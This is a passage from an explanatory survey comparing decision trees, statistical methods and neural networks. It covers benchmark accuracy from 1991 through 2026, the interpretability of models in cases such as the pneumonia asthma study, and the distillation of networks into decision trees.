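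None of this contradicts Aytekin, whose trees have a linear formula in each leaf. Neighbouring formulas agree where they meet, whereas an ordinary classification tree jumps from one class to another. The gap also nearly disappears if only the final classification matters. Kumar constructs a smooth score with finite Radon total variation that equals 1 inside the box and is lower everywhere outside. Classifying a point as positive when its score reaches 1 recovers the box exactly. But just outside the box the score is almost 1 while the tree outputs 0, so an observer who sees only the classifications would miss a large difference between the two models. Kumar proves that such a score exists but doesn't show that training would find it.

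### Hybrids built on purpose

Some researchers combine paradigms deliberately. In the early 1990s Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), which turns a set of rules into a network and then trains it. *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) describes the conversion. Known facts become inputs, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, and final conclusions become outputs. Each condition of a rule becomes a connection with a large weight. For the rule "*b* if *d*, *e* and *f*", for example, a sigmoid unit could have three weights of 4 and a bias of −10. It would output 0.88 if all three conditions hold and at most 0.12 otherwise. KBANN also adds connections with weights near zero, so that backpropagation can include facts the rules left out.

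Shavlik reports a test on 106 DNA sequences, half of them promoters, the sites where a cell starts to read a gene. KBANN's initial rules came from the biological literature and were so strict that they recognised none of the promoters. In leave-one-out cross-validation, KBANN made 4 errors, an ordinary backpropagation network 8 and ID3 19. The data set is small, and the two networks differ by only four errors. In other tasks, KBANN's advantage over ordinary networks disappeared once there was plenty of training data. Shavlik suggests treating the initial rules as equivalent to a certain number of training examples.

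Towell and Shavlik could also turn the trained network back into rules. In Shavlik's illustration, a unit fires when its input exceeds 11. Three of its connections have weights of about 6.1 and four have weights of about 1.1. Any two strong connections contribute 12.2, while one strong connection and all four weak ones contribute only 10.5. The unit therefore follows the rule "at least two of these three", and the weak connections don't matter. The method requires weights that fall into a few clear groups, so it worked well mainly on networks that had started as rules. Training can also change what a hidden unit represents while its label stays the same. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes a system with a similar starting point. It converts a decision tree written by a user into a network with a matching structure and smooths the tree's tests so that training can adjust them.

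Other neuro-symbolic systems connect a network to a separate symbolic program. DeepProbLog, from 2018, can learn to read handwritten digits when the only labels are the sums of pairs. If the label is 3, the program adds up the probabilities the network gives to 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, and 3 and 0. Training by backpropagation then raises that total. The program always adds correctly, but the network may give it the wrong digits. If every training pair contained one 0 and one 1, a network that swapped the two would still get every sum right.

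A language model that writes a program or a formal proof is a looser hybrid. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so users don't have to trust the model that wrote it, but they still have to check that the formal statement expresses what they meant. Programs are also symbolic, and people can read and test them, but this doesn't make the model that wrote them any more transparent. In the opinion essay *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, Sun (2026) expects symbols to matter less for the internal workings of AI and more as an interface through which people specify and check what it does.

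### The same function in different forms

The equivalences show that the paradigms overlap in the functions they can represent and sometimes in the solutions their training finds. But converting a model doesn't necessarily make it easier to examine. A converted network makes the same errors as the original, and a person or a proof program may need far longer to find them in one form than in the other.

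Decision trees aren't always easier to read than neural networks. Suppose a model must decide whether an odd number of 20 yes-or-no features are "yes". A tree that tests one feature at a time has to test all 20 on every path, so it needs 1,048,576 leaves. A network can do it with 20 hidden units, where the first is on if at least one feature is "yes", the second if at least two are, and so on. The output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. A person can check that design in a minute. If backpropagation had found a network for the same task, its weights might follow no such pattern, and the person would have to work out what the network does from the individual weights.

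## Which paradigm predicts best from the same data?

If a decision tree predicts as accurately as a neural network, a bank or hospital loses no accuracy by using the tree, which its staff can read. If the tree is less accurate, applicants or patients bear the extra errors, and someone has to decide whether being able to check the model justifies them. Researchers have measured the difference in accuracy since about 1990. It has often been small on tabular data, where the more accurate model varies by data set, but it is enormous on images and language.

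### Trees against networks in 1991

Shavlik and colleagues compared ID3 with perceptrons and backpropagation on data about soybean diseases, chess endgames, hearing disorders, heart disease and English pronunciation. Except in one large pronunciation test, they trained each program on two-thirds of the examples, tested it on the rest and averaged the results over ten random splits. These are the percentages of test examples that each program classified correctly:

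| Data set | ID3 | Perceptron | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean diseases | 89.0 | 92.9 | 94.1 |
| Chess endgames | 97.0 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Hearing disorders | 75.5 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| Heart disease | 71.2 | 60.5 | 80.6 |
| Pronunciation ("A" sounds only) | 63.1 | 57.2 | 66.4 |
| Geometric mean | 78.5 | 73.8 | 82.2 |

Backpropagation's lead over ID3 was statistically significant only for soybeans and heart disease, which account for three-quarters of the total difference. Heart disease was the only data set with numeric features, but other studies from the time had conflicting results on whether such features give networks an advantage. The average training time was 98 seconds for ID3, 130 seconds for the perceptron and 15,100 seconds (over four hours) for backpropagation.

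The perceptron did surprisingly well for a method that many researchers had abandoned. In the soybean and hearing data, a flat boundary could separate each class from the rest in all ten training sets. Shavlik and colleagues think the most likely reason is that experts had carefully designed the features to reflect the differences between the classes. In the chess data, for instance, the features were high-level descriptions of a position that had taken people considerable effort to devise, and a simple model can do well when people have already done that work.

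The researchers also replaced some feature values and labels with random ones. Backpropagation then did best on soybeans and chess, ID3 did best on hearing disorders, and the two got worse at about the same rate on the other datasets. A network weighs all the features at once, whereas one wrong value near the root of a tree can send an example down the wrong branch. Backpropagation also coped better with missing values. With few training examples, both connectionist methods beat ID3 on soybeans and pronunciation, perhaps because a small training set produces a tree made up mostly of small disjuncts. On chess and hearing disorders, the size of the training set made little difference to the ranking.

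### StatLog's results

Shavlik and colleagues did not test any statistical methods. StatLog, the European project from the first section, did. Its members could tune a program using only the training set, and a less experienced user at a second site then repeated the procedure. Michie and colleagues still warn that each result depends partly on how well somebody wrote the program and on the user's skill in "coaxing the best out of the technique". The error rates of four programs, in per cent, show how much the ranking varied:

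| Data set | C4.5 (tree) | Backpropagation | Linear discriminant | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 15.5 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 18.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 14.9 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 4.7 |
| Satellite images | 15.0 | 13.9 | 17.1 | 9.4 |
| Diabetes | 27.0 | 24.8 | 22.5 | 32.4 |
| Space shuttle control | 0.10 | 0.43 | 4.83 | 0.44 |

Decision trees took three of the top six places across two credit data sets. In at least one of these, the labels recorded a person's decisions rather than who repaid. Michie and colleagues suggest that people tend to make such decisions one step at a time, as a tree does. Trees suited the shuttle data because the true boundaries between the classes run parallel to the feature axes. Nearest neighbour, which StatLog counted as statistical, was the best method for images.

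The five best programs were all symbolic on three of the 22 data sets and all statistical on one. Neural networks and statistical methods tended to do well on the same data sets, which is further evidence that the distinction between those two paradigms is slight.

An error rate counts all mistakes equally, but some do more harm than others. For its head injury data, StatLog assigned a penalty to each kind of mistake. Labelling every patient as seriously ill gave an average penalty of 44.1. Logistic regression, a statistical method, averaged 18.0, while C4.5 averaged 82.6. C4.5's poor result reflects the program rather than the paradigm, since it had no way to take the penalties into account. CART, another tree program, did take them into account and averaged 20.4.

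### Tables of data in 2025 and 2026

For years, the usual advice for tabular data was to use gradient-boosted trees. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) still write in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on such data. They explain that table columns, unlike image pixels, have no natural order, so a network has no spatial pattern to exploit.

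Recent benchmarks contradict the claim that trees generally win. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) kept only 51 of 1,053 data sets from earlier comparisons, rejecting the rest for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or not posing a real prediction task. It tested 16 kinds of model, most of them with 200 random settings in addition to the default. When it used only the best setting for each model, CatBoost (boosted trees) came first. When it combined the predictions from several settings of the same model, the top three were TabM (a neural network), LightGBM (boosted trees) and RealMLP (another neural network).

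The winner therefore depended on the choice of procedure. Erickson and colleagues call the contest between boosted trees and deep learning a false dichotomy, because a combination of the two predicted better than either alone. They disclose that several of them helped create models on the list, including RealMLP.

TabPFNv2, a pretrained tabular model, led on tables with up to 10,000 training rows. This kind of neural network can make predictions from a new table without changing its weights. Its developers usually train it on a vast number of artificial tables. A program makes each table by drawing a random graph of variables, calculating each variable as a random function of those that feed into it, and picking some variables as features and another as the label. The network learns to predict the missing labels in these tables. A bank can then give the network its records of past applicants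 and a new application, and the network outputs a prediction in a single pass, much as a language model can pick up a task from examples in a prompt.

By October 2026, pretrained models had overtaken boosted trees on larger collections too. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the standings on TabArena and on BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 data sets. BeyondArena includes larger tables and tests in which the new cases come from a later period or from different groups. Both benchmarks use Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means that a model should win ten comparisons for each one it loses. TabArena sets the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000. Improvability is the average percentage by which a model's error would fall if the user switched to the best model for each data set, so lower is better.

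| Model | Type | TabArena Elo | TabArena improvability | BeyondArena Elo | BeyondArena improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM (Google) | Pretrained | 1,781 | 6.6% | 1,274 | 10.8% |
| Causilo | Pretrained | 1,780 | 9.1% | 1,329 | 12.0% |
| TabAbax | Pretrained | 1,676 | 11.1% | 1,238 | 14.5% |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% | 1,150 | 17.4% |
| XGBoost, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 17.8% | 1,113 | 19.0% |

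Cheng and colleagues rank their own model, TabAbax, 11th of 99 entries on TabArena and 10th of 41 on BeyondArena. TabPFN-3.5 and the best of the Kumo models, which *Seldon TFM family* (2026) lists as NVIDIA's, rank above all five models in the table on both benchmarks. The leading model changes quickly. In May, *TabPFN-3* (2026) claimed that its model beat every other model that predicts in a single pass, but by October it had a TabArena rating of 1,626.

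TabFM's lead over LightGBM implies a win rate of 89% on TabArena but only 67% on BeyondArena. Networks trained from scratch on each table are also competitive. One of them, RealMLP, ranked 12th on BeyondArena, ahead of LightGBM at 19th.

Pretrained models predict well but are hard to inspect. TabAbax has about 29 million weights and uses the bank's own records as input to every prediction, so there is no list of rules to check. Cheng and colleagues warn that mislabelled records can make the predictions worse without any visible sign.

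The predictions also depend on the artificial tables. When Cheng and colleagues changed only how they generated these tables, the model's rating on numeric predictions rose by 228 points, although this figure comes from only 13 data sets. Their program also discards artificial tables whose labels are too hard to predict from the features. They acknowledge that this may weaken the model on noisy real data, where the outcome is hard to predict from the features. Loan repayment could easily be such a case.

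### Images, language and long tasks

No method from the other paradigms matches deep networks at recognising objects in photographs, writing text or carrying out long tasks on a computer. The older methods had difficulty with the number of features in StatLog's handwriting images. The original images were 16 by 16 pixels, and most of the programs could not handle 256 features, one grey level per pixel, so the researchers had to shrink the images to 4 by 4 before running the comparison.

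A decision tree usually tests one feature at a time, and a single pixel reveals almost nothing about what a photograph shows. If a cat moves ten pixels to the left, nearly every pixel along its outline changes, and a tree that learned to recognise the cat in its old position would need new tests for the new one. Many image networks apply the same small set of weights at every position, so they only have to learn once what an edge or an ear looks like. Language poses a similar problem because a word's meaning depends on other words that may be anywhere in the text.

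Nobody has found a way to write down the features that would let a readable model compete with a neural network. Kernel machines don't solve this, because somebody has to choose the kernel in advance. Hybrids that run code or call a proof checker still rely on a network to interpret the request.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that more accurate models must be harder to understand. She starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Leo Breiman, one of the creators of CART, named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a family of models *F* and a small tolerance *ε*, the Rashomon set contains every model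 in *F* whose error is within *ε* of the lowest in the family. Rudin argues that when this set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand, so developers should look for one before they use an opaque model for decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment.

StatLog's Australian credit data illustrate the first step. C4.5, backpropagation and the linear discriminant had error rates between 14.1% and 15.5%. With 690 applicants, the standard error of each rate is about 1.3 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the differences. The 850 near-optimal trees that one program found for a spam filter, described in the section on decision trees, are an example of a Rashomon set whose members have been listed.

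Rudin's best-known example is the prediction of re-arrest. She and her colleagues found that a short list of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that some US courts use. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. Neither method is very accurate, which helps to explain why they perform similarly. If an outcome depends largely on chance or on facts that nobody recorded, a complicated model can't predict it much better than a simple one.

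She also objects to comparisons that only test methods on a fixed data set. In practice, people who can read a model may notice mistakes in the data, as researchers did in a study of pneumonia patients, and can then correct the data and retrain. Michie and colleagues had made a similar criticism of their own project, since a real application should involve repeated discussion between the person who builds the classifier and an expert in the field. A benchmark without this step may underestimate readable models.

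The 2026 rankings are evidence on the other side, but Elo ratings reflect only how often a model wins, not by how much. Improvability better shows the size of the gap. If LightGBM had an error rate of 10% on a typical TabArena data set, its score of 17.1% would mean that the best model there had an error rate of about 8.3%. For 100,000 loan applications, that is about 1,700 fewer mistakes, which is not negligible. But a tuned combination of boosted trees is not a readable model either, so this comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable one.

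A fairer candidate is the generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature:

*y* = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *fₙ*(*xₙ*)

A person can plot each curve and see how income or age alone affects the prediction. According to Seet and colleagues, such models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small data sets. They lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of features, and adding terms for those combinations makes the models harder to read.

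Rudin limits her claim about equal accuracy mainly to data with meaningful features. Good simple models tend to exist for such data, but they aren't guaranteed. On StatLog's digits, C4.5 made three times as many errors as nearest neighbour, and no other tree program in the project did much better. For language, nobody has produced a readable model that predicts nearly as well as a deep network. Even when a simple model exists, finding it can take a lot of computing time, as the running times for optimal trees showed.

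Models with equal accuracy can also produce different decisions about the same person. If two models each misclassify 15% of applicants, but never the same ones, they disagree about 30% of all applicants. A bank that replaces an opaque model with an equally accurate readable one could therefore change 30% of its decisions without changing its overall error rate.

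## Can people understand what each kind of model has learned?

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was among their most accurate models, but they decided it was too risky to use on patients because they couldn't tell what it had learned.

### The pneumonia study

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals. The aim was to identify patients who could safely recover at home, which costs less than hospital care and is usually more comfortable. About 11% of the patients had died. Clinical experts chose 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and a history of asthma. The researchers trained a model with each method on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.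 The methods included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, a rule learner, a tree with probabilistic splits and a neural network.

Sending the wrong patient home could be fatal, so Cooper and colleagues measured how many patients died among those each model had predicted would survive. Of the 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. When the share selected varied from 10% to 60%, the eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other, and none differed significantly from that of logistic regression. They estimated that a study would need about 450,000 patients, on average, to distinguish logistic regression from one of the other models.

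The models differed much more in size. One used nine features and ten numerical parameters, while the neural network had 63 inputs, eight hidden units and about 600 weights. Cooper and colleagues warned that it was hard to inspect what such a network had learned, or to add medical knowledge missing from the training data.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the network was never used on patients. On one of the project's data sets, the rule learner found that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Suppose 20% of asthmatics would die without intensive care, 5% die with it, and 11% of other patients die. The hospital records show only the 5% and the 11%, so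 a model trained on them would recommend sending asthmatics home, where 20% would die.

Cooper and colleagues stated that, because their data covered only hospital patients, they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption failed for patients with asthma. Testing the models could not expose the problem because the test patients had received the same kind of care, and a model that treats asthma as a good sign makes better predictions for those patients.

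The researchers assumed that the network had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have repaired it, for instance by retraining it without the asthma feature, but they knew about the asthma problem only because they could read the rule learner's rules. The network might have learned other dangerous patterns that the rule learner had missed. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive unusually intensive care and so appear at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same asthma pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

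Choosing logistic regression over the neural network meant accepting lower accuracy. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. On one of the project's data sets, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the data set that Caruana and colleagues later reused, the difference was about 0.02.

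### Additive models that a doctor can edit

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model as accurate as the network and as easy to correct as logistic regression. They used the data on the 14,199 patients again, this time to fit the generalised additive models from the previous section and an extended version, GA2M, that includes some pairs of features. Their program first fits the best model it can with single features, then ranks all the pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors. Cross-validation determines how many pairs to keep, in this case 10 of 1,035. A person can view each pair as a heat map.

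They tested the same methods on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. It had 195,901 training patients and 3,956 features. These are the AUC scores:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
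| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive models did about as well as the tree ensembles or better. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but the original network beat logistic regression by about 0.02. The same lead here would give it a score of roughly 0.86, level with GA2M.

Each curve or heat map gives a patient a risk score. The program adds the scores to a baseline and converts the total into a probability with a sigmoid. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a total of −2.2. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, which would raise the total to at least −1.2 and the risk to at least 23%.

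In this model asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but the effect now appeared in its own graph. A doctor can delete that graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The graphs also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these two patterns have the same cause as the asthma pattern. The odd shape of the heart rate graph led them to a quirk in the records. The rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, meaning it was normal or not measured, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

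In a later talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana insists that developers keep a troublesome feature in the model. If they remove asthma before training, features that often accompany it, such as wheezing, can absorb part of its effect, and the error becomes harder to find. He also points out that whether the model is correct depends on its use. A health insurer predicting how many patients will die under the usual care can use the asthma graph as it is, but a hospital deciding whom to admit has to change it. Doctors have to supply the new value from their own knowledge, because the records don't show what happens to asthmatics who stay at home.

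### Following, grasping and correcting

Understanding a model can mean following one of its decisions, knowing how the whole model works, or predicting and correcting its behaviour. A person may be able to do one of these without the others.

In the readmission model, for example, a doctor can sort the terms by how much each one raises a patient's risk. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning within 30 days. The four largest terms were all counts of earlier hospital stays, and together they tripled the odds. But the six largest terms account for only about 1.5 of the 5 points that separate this patient from the average. The rest comes from the model's other 4,450 terms, which are too many graphs for anyone to keep in mind.

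The same model can also be drawn as different sets of graphs. Caruana shows that part of a single feature's effect can move into the heat map for a pair of features without changing any prediction, just as 10*x* can be written as 5*x* + 5*x* or as 100*x* − 90*x*. Two people could therefore study different graphs of the same model and reach different conclusions about the effect of age.

The algorithms from earlier sections compare as follows:

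| Model | Following one decision | Grasping the whole | Predicting and correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | Read one path | Possible with a few dozen leaves | Easy, and editing a leaf affects only the cases that reach it |
| Tree ensemble | Combine hundreds of paths | Impractical | Hard, because many trees may contain the same error |
| Linear support vector machine | Add up one product per feature | Possible with few features | Easy, but changing a weight affects almost every case |
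| Kernel support vector machine | Compare the case with the support vectors | Rarely possible beyond two or three features | Hard, because there are no weights for the original features |
| Principal component analysis | Makes no decisions, but the position of a case is a weighted sum | Depends on whether the components have a clear meaning | A user can drop a component, but may lose useful information |
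| Neural network | Possible only as arithmetic | Impractical without special methods | Usually requires retraining |

A person can follow a model's arithmetic without understanding what the model has learned. The linear support vector machine from the six-point example gives (4,3) a score of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 − 2 = 1.5, where each product is a weight times a measured feature. Someone could also work through the pneumonia network's 600 weights with a calculator and get the same probability of death as the network, but the eight intermediate numbers would have no medical meaning.

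A set of rules can be hard to understand as a whole. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the Pittsburgh project's ideal as a model that uses a few key findings and is simple enough for a doctor to work out on paper. But the rule learner's models in the comparison by Cooper and colleagues contained between 90 and 427 rules. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side, so a doctor could read the asthma rule in seconds but could not tell from it alone what the model would predict for a particular patient with asthma.

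### Can the model teach a person?

Donald Michie, whose chess problem led to ID3, proposed a stricter standard in 1988. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, summarise his three criteria:

- A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data.
- A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbolic form.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to people, who then perform better than people who have only studied the data.

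Neural networks meet the weak criterion. A decision tree meets the strong one even if it has 10,000 leaves, because Michie's definition requires symbols but doesn't limit their number. Testing whether a learner is ultra-strong requires an experiment with people. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) notes that Michie assumed the readable form would be symbolic. A network that taught through well-chosen examples would therefore fall outside his scheme, even if people learned just as much from it.

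Muggleton and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement. They define a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly. In their first experiment, 78 cognitive science students read short logic programs that defined four family relations without naming them. The students answered seven questions about each program and also had to say what relation it described. Some students named a relation correctly, some named it wrongly, and a few gave no name:

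| Relation | Correct name: students | Correct name: average score | Wrong name: students | Wrong name: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

People apparently understand a rule better when they can connect it to a concept they already have, although more able students may simply have done better at both tasks. A program's length was a poor guide to its difficulty. "Great-grandparent" took eight rules when the program had no separate definition of "parent", while "ancestor" never took more than four. But students scored lowest on "ancestor", whose definition refers to itself (a parent's ancestor is also an ancestor).

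The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion directly. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about fictional chemicals, so the participants couldn't rely on what they knew about families. They could not work out the relation from the examples alone, but when given the definition that a program called Metagol had learned from examples, they applied it correctly to new cases. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning and recommends the criterion as a central goal for AI systems that do science. But the definition was short, so the result doesn't show that people could learn from a model with hundreds of rules.

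Symbolic explanations can also make people perform worse. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) describes an experiment in which people learned simple two-player games with the help of machine-learned rules. Rules within certain limits on mental effort improved their play, but people given rules outside those limits did significantly worse than people who had no help. According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), a learned rule is likely to do harm if understanding it means searching through more possibilities than a person can hold in working memory.

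### Redundant conditions in decision trees

Even a small tree can give a misleading explanation of a decision. The usual explanation is the path from the root to the leaf, but some conditions on the path may make no difference. In StatLog's iris tree, for example, a flower reaches one of the *virginica* leaves if its petals are longer than 2.65 cm, no longer than 4.95 cm and wider than 1.65 cm. The upper limit on length is redundant because the tree classifies every flower with longer petals as *virginica* too.

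Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that some tasks make redundant conditions unavoidable. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has at least one of ten warning signs. A correct tree has to check all ten signs before it accepts an applicant, because any unchecked sign could reverse the decision. The last check also has a branch for applicants who have only that sign. Their path contains ten conditions, although that sign alone is enough for a refusal. With *m* signs, every correct tree, even the smallest possible one, has a path of *m* conditions where one would do.

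Izza and colleagues also found redundancy in trees from textbooks and in trees that several programs had learned from public data. Even in published examples of trees optimised for small size, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained redundant features. One path tested five features when two were enough. In trees for more complex data, a path could have over seven times as many redundant features as necessary ones.

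Redundant conditions are easy to remove. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) describes a method that drops one condition from a path and checks whether the remaining conditions are compatible with any path to a different class. If they aren't, the condition was redundant. The running time grows with the square of the tree's size, so the method is fast enough for any tree a person might try to read.

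Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. That definition is narrow, and the students' trouble with "ancestor" is evidence against using length as the only measure. A person can still follow a redundant path to the correct leaf, but the path can mislead them about why the tree made its decision. A doctor may concentrate on symptoms that don't affect the diagnosis, and the applicant with one warning sign may think the other nine answers counted against them.

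### Experiments with users

Several experiments have compared ways of presenting a model. Muggleton and colleagues review four of them:

- Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked people to rank models by how understandable they seemed. Decision trees ranked above sets of rules.
- Huysmans and colleagues (2011) gave people problems to solve with different formats. Decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid, gave the best results for accuracy, speed and confidence.
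- Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) compared independent rules with an ordered list in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. People who saw the independent rules were three times as accurate when they described what a class contained, and they finished faster.
- Lim and colleagues (2009) found that people understood a system better when they learned why it had done something than when they learned why it had not done something else.

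The results of Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that much of the difficulty comes from remembering earlier conditions. Each step down a decision tree also adds a condition to remember, which may explain why people don't always do best with the format they rate as understandable.

The experiments that matter most for safety tested whether people could notice a model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which about 3,800 people predicted the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some participants could see the model's weights, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But seeing the weights didn't lead people to follow the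 model's predictions more closely, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded participants.

In the pneumonia case, being able to read the model did expose a dangerous error, but the task was different. The Pittsburgh researchers included medical experts, and they examined the model for faults before anyone used it. The participants in the apartment experiments were members of the public who judged one prediction after another. A hospital that shows a busy doctor the model's workings beside each prediction may get the same result as the apartment experiments.

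### Who reads the model, and what the features mean

The asthma rule looked wrong only to people who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A programmer without medical training could have read it and approved it. Readability therefore helps only if someone who knows the subject examines the model and has the authority to change it.

Experts can also find explanations for patterns that aren't real. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, the risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. They suggest that retirement might explain the earlier jump, through changes in activity or health insurance, and that the later one may arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. But they admit that either jump could come from overfitting or an unrecorded feature, and they recommend training on other samples to see whether the later one persists. Experts who accept the first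 plausible explanation may leave an error in the model, but they could also remove a real discovery if they trust their own expectations too much.

To understand a rule, people also need to understand the features it uses. The pneumonia rules were readable because doctors already used terms such as "asthma" and "blood pressure". *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that a program can translate into logical rules. When the inputs aren't already yes-or-no features, a second network can learn such features for the rules to use, but Baugh and colleagues acknowledge that people can't readily interpret them. For numerical data, they offer an alternative that learns thresholds, so each new feature is a test such as "age above 67".

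That solution works for a table of patients but not for photographs, because individual pixels mean little. Principal components cause the same difficulty. Anyone can follow a decision tree that sends patients home when their fourth component is below 1.3, but a doctor can't judge whether that rule is safe without knowing what the component measures.

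## Can trees, probes and principal components explain a neural network?

Nobody can check a large neural network by reading its weights, so researchers often fit a simpler model to it and read that instead. They call the result a post-hoc explanation because a separate method produces it after training. Many of the simpler models come from the older paradigms. A decision tree can imitate the network's outputs, and linear classifiers and principal components can summarise its activations.

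### Training a tree to imitate a network

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. An exact conversion of a network into a tree is usually enormous, so distillation produces an approximate copy that is small enough to read.

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed an early program of this kind, TREPAN, in the mid-1990s. *X-TREPAN* (2015), which extends it, explains that TREPAN uses the network as an oracle, meaning that it can submit any input and treat the network's output as the label. Ordinary tree learners run short of examples as the tree deepens. After ten levels of splits in a balanced tree, 10,000 training examples leave only about ten per branch, too few to choose the next test reliably. TREPAN avoids this problem by generating artificial examples when a node has too few and using the network to label them.

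TREPAN also grows its trees in a different order from ID3. At each step, it expands the node that promises the largest gain in fidelity, which *NN2Rules* (2022) defines as the fraction of test cases on which the extracted model and the network give the same answer. A tree with high fidelity can still fail to reproduce many of the network's mistakes. Suppose a network misclassifies 10 of 100 test cases and a tree agrees with it on 95. If all five disagreements fall among the network's errors, the tree reproduces only five of the ten, and anyone who uses it to look for faults will miss the other five. For this reason, *NN2Rules* also measures fidelity on the errors alone.

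A decision tree can be more accurate when it is trained on a neural network's outputs instead of the original labels. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained soft trees to recognise handwritten digits. A tree trained on the true labels reached 94.5% accuracy, one trained on the network's outputs reached 96.8%, and the network itself reached 99.2%. The network's probabilities contain more information than a label does. For example, they can show that a particular 8 looks like a 3. But each node of a soft tree weighs all the pixels at once, which makes it harder to interpret than the single-feature test in an ordinary decision tree.

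These methods use only the network's outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) proves that a program can do better by also using the activations. If a network implicitly computes a decision tree, and its activations represent the tree's paths in a simple linear way, the program can recover the tree in polynomial time, which doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But a network that writes text may not compute any small tree.

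Controllers are harder to imitate because their actions determine which situations they meet next. One slightly wrong move can take the student to a state that the teacher never reached, so the training data has no examples of it. VIPER, an algorithm that Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, lets the student act and records the states it reaches. The teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each state, and VIPER adds these examples to the training data and trains a new tree. States in which a wrong action would do more harm get more weight.

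### A power grid controlled by a tree

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (June 2026), Dmitruka and Freivalds tested distillation on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The controller relieves overloaded lines by changing how equipment is connected inside a substation, and has 219 possible actions. They trained a network by reinforcement learning, then sampled its actions in states where at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. They used these samples to train a random forest and a single decision tree with 100 leaves.

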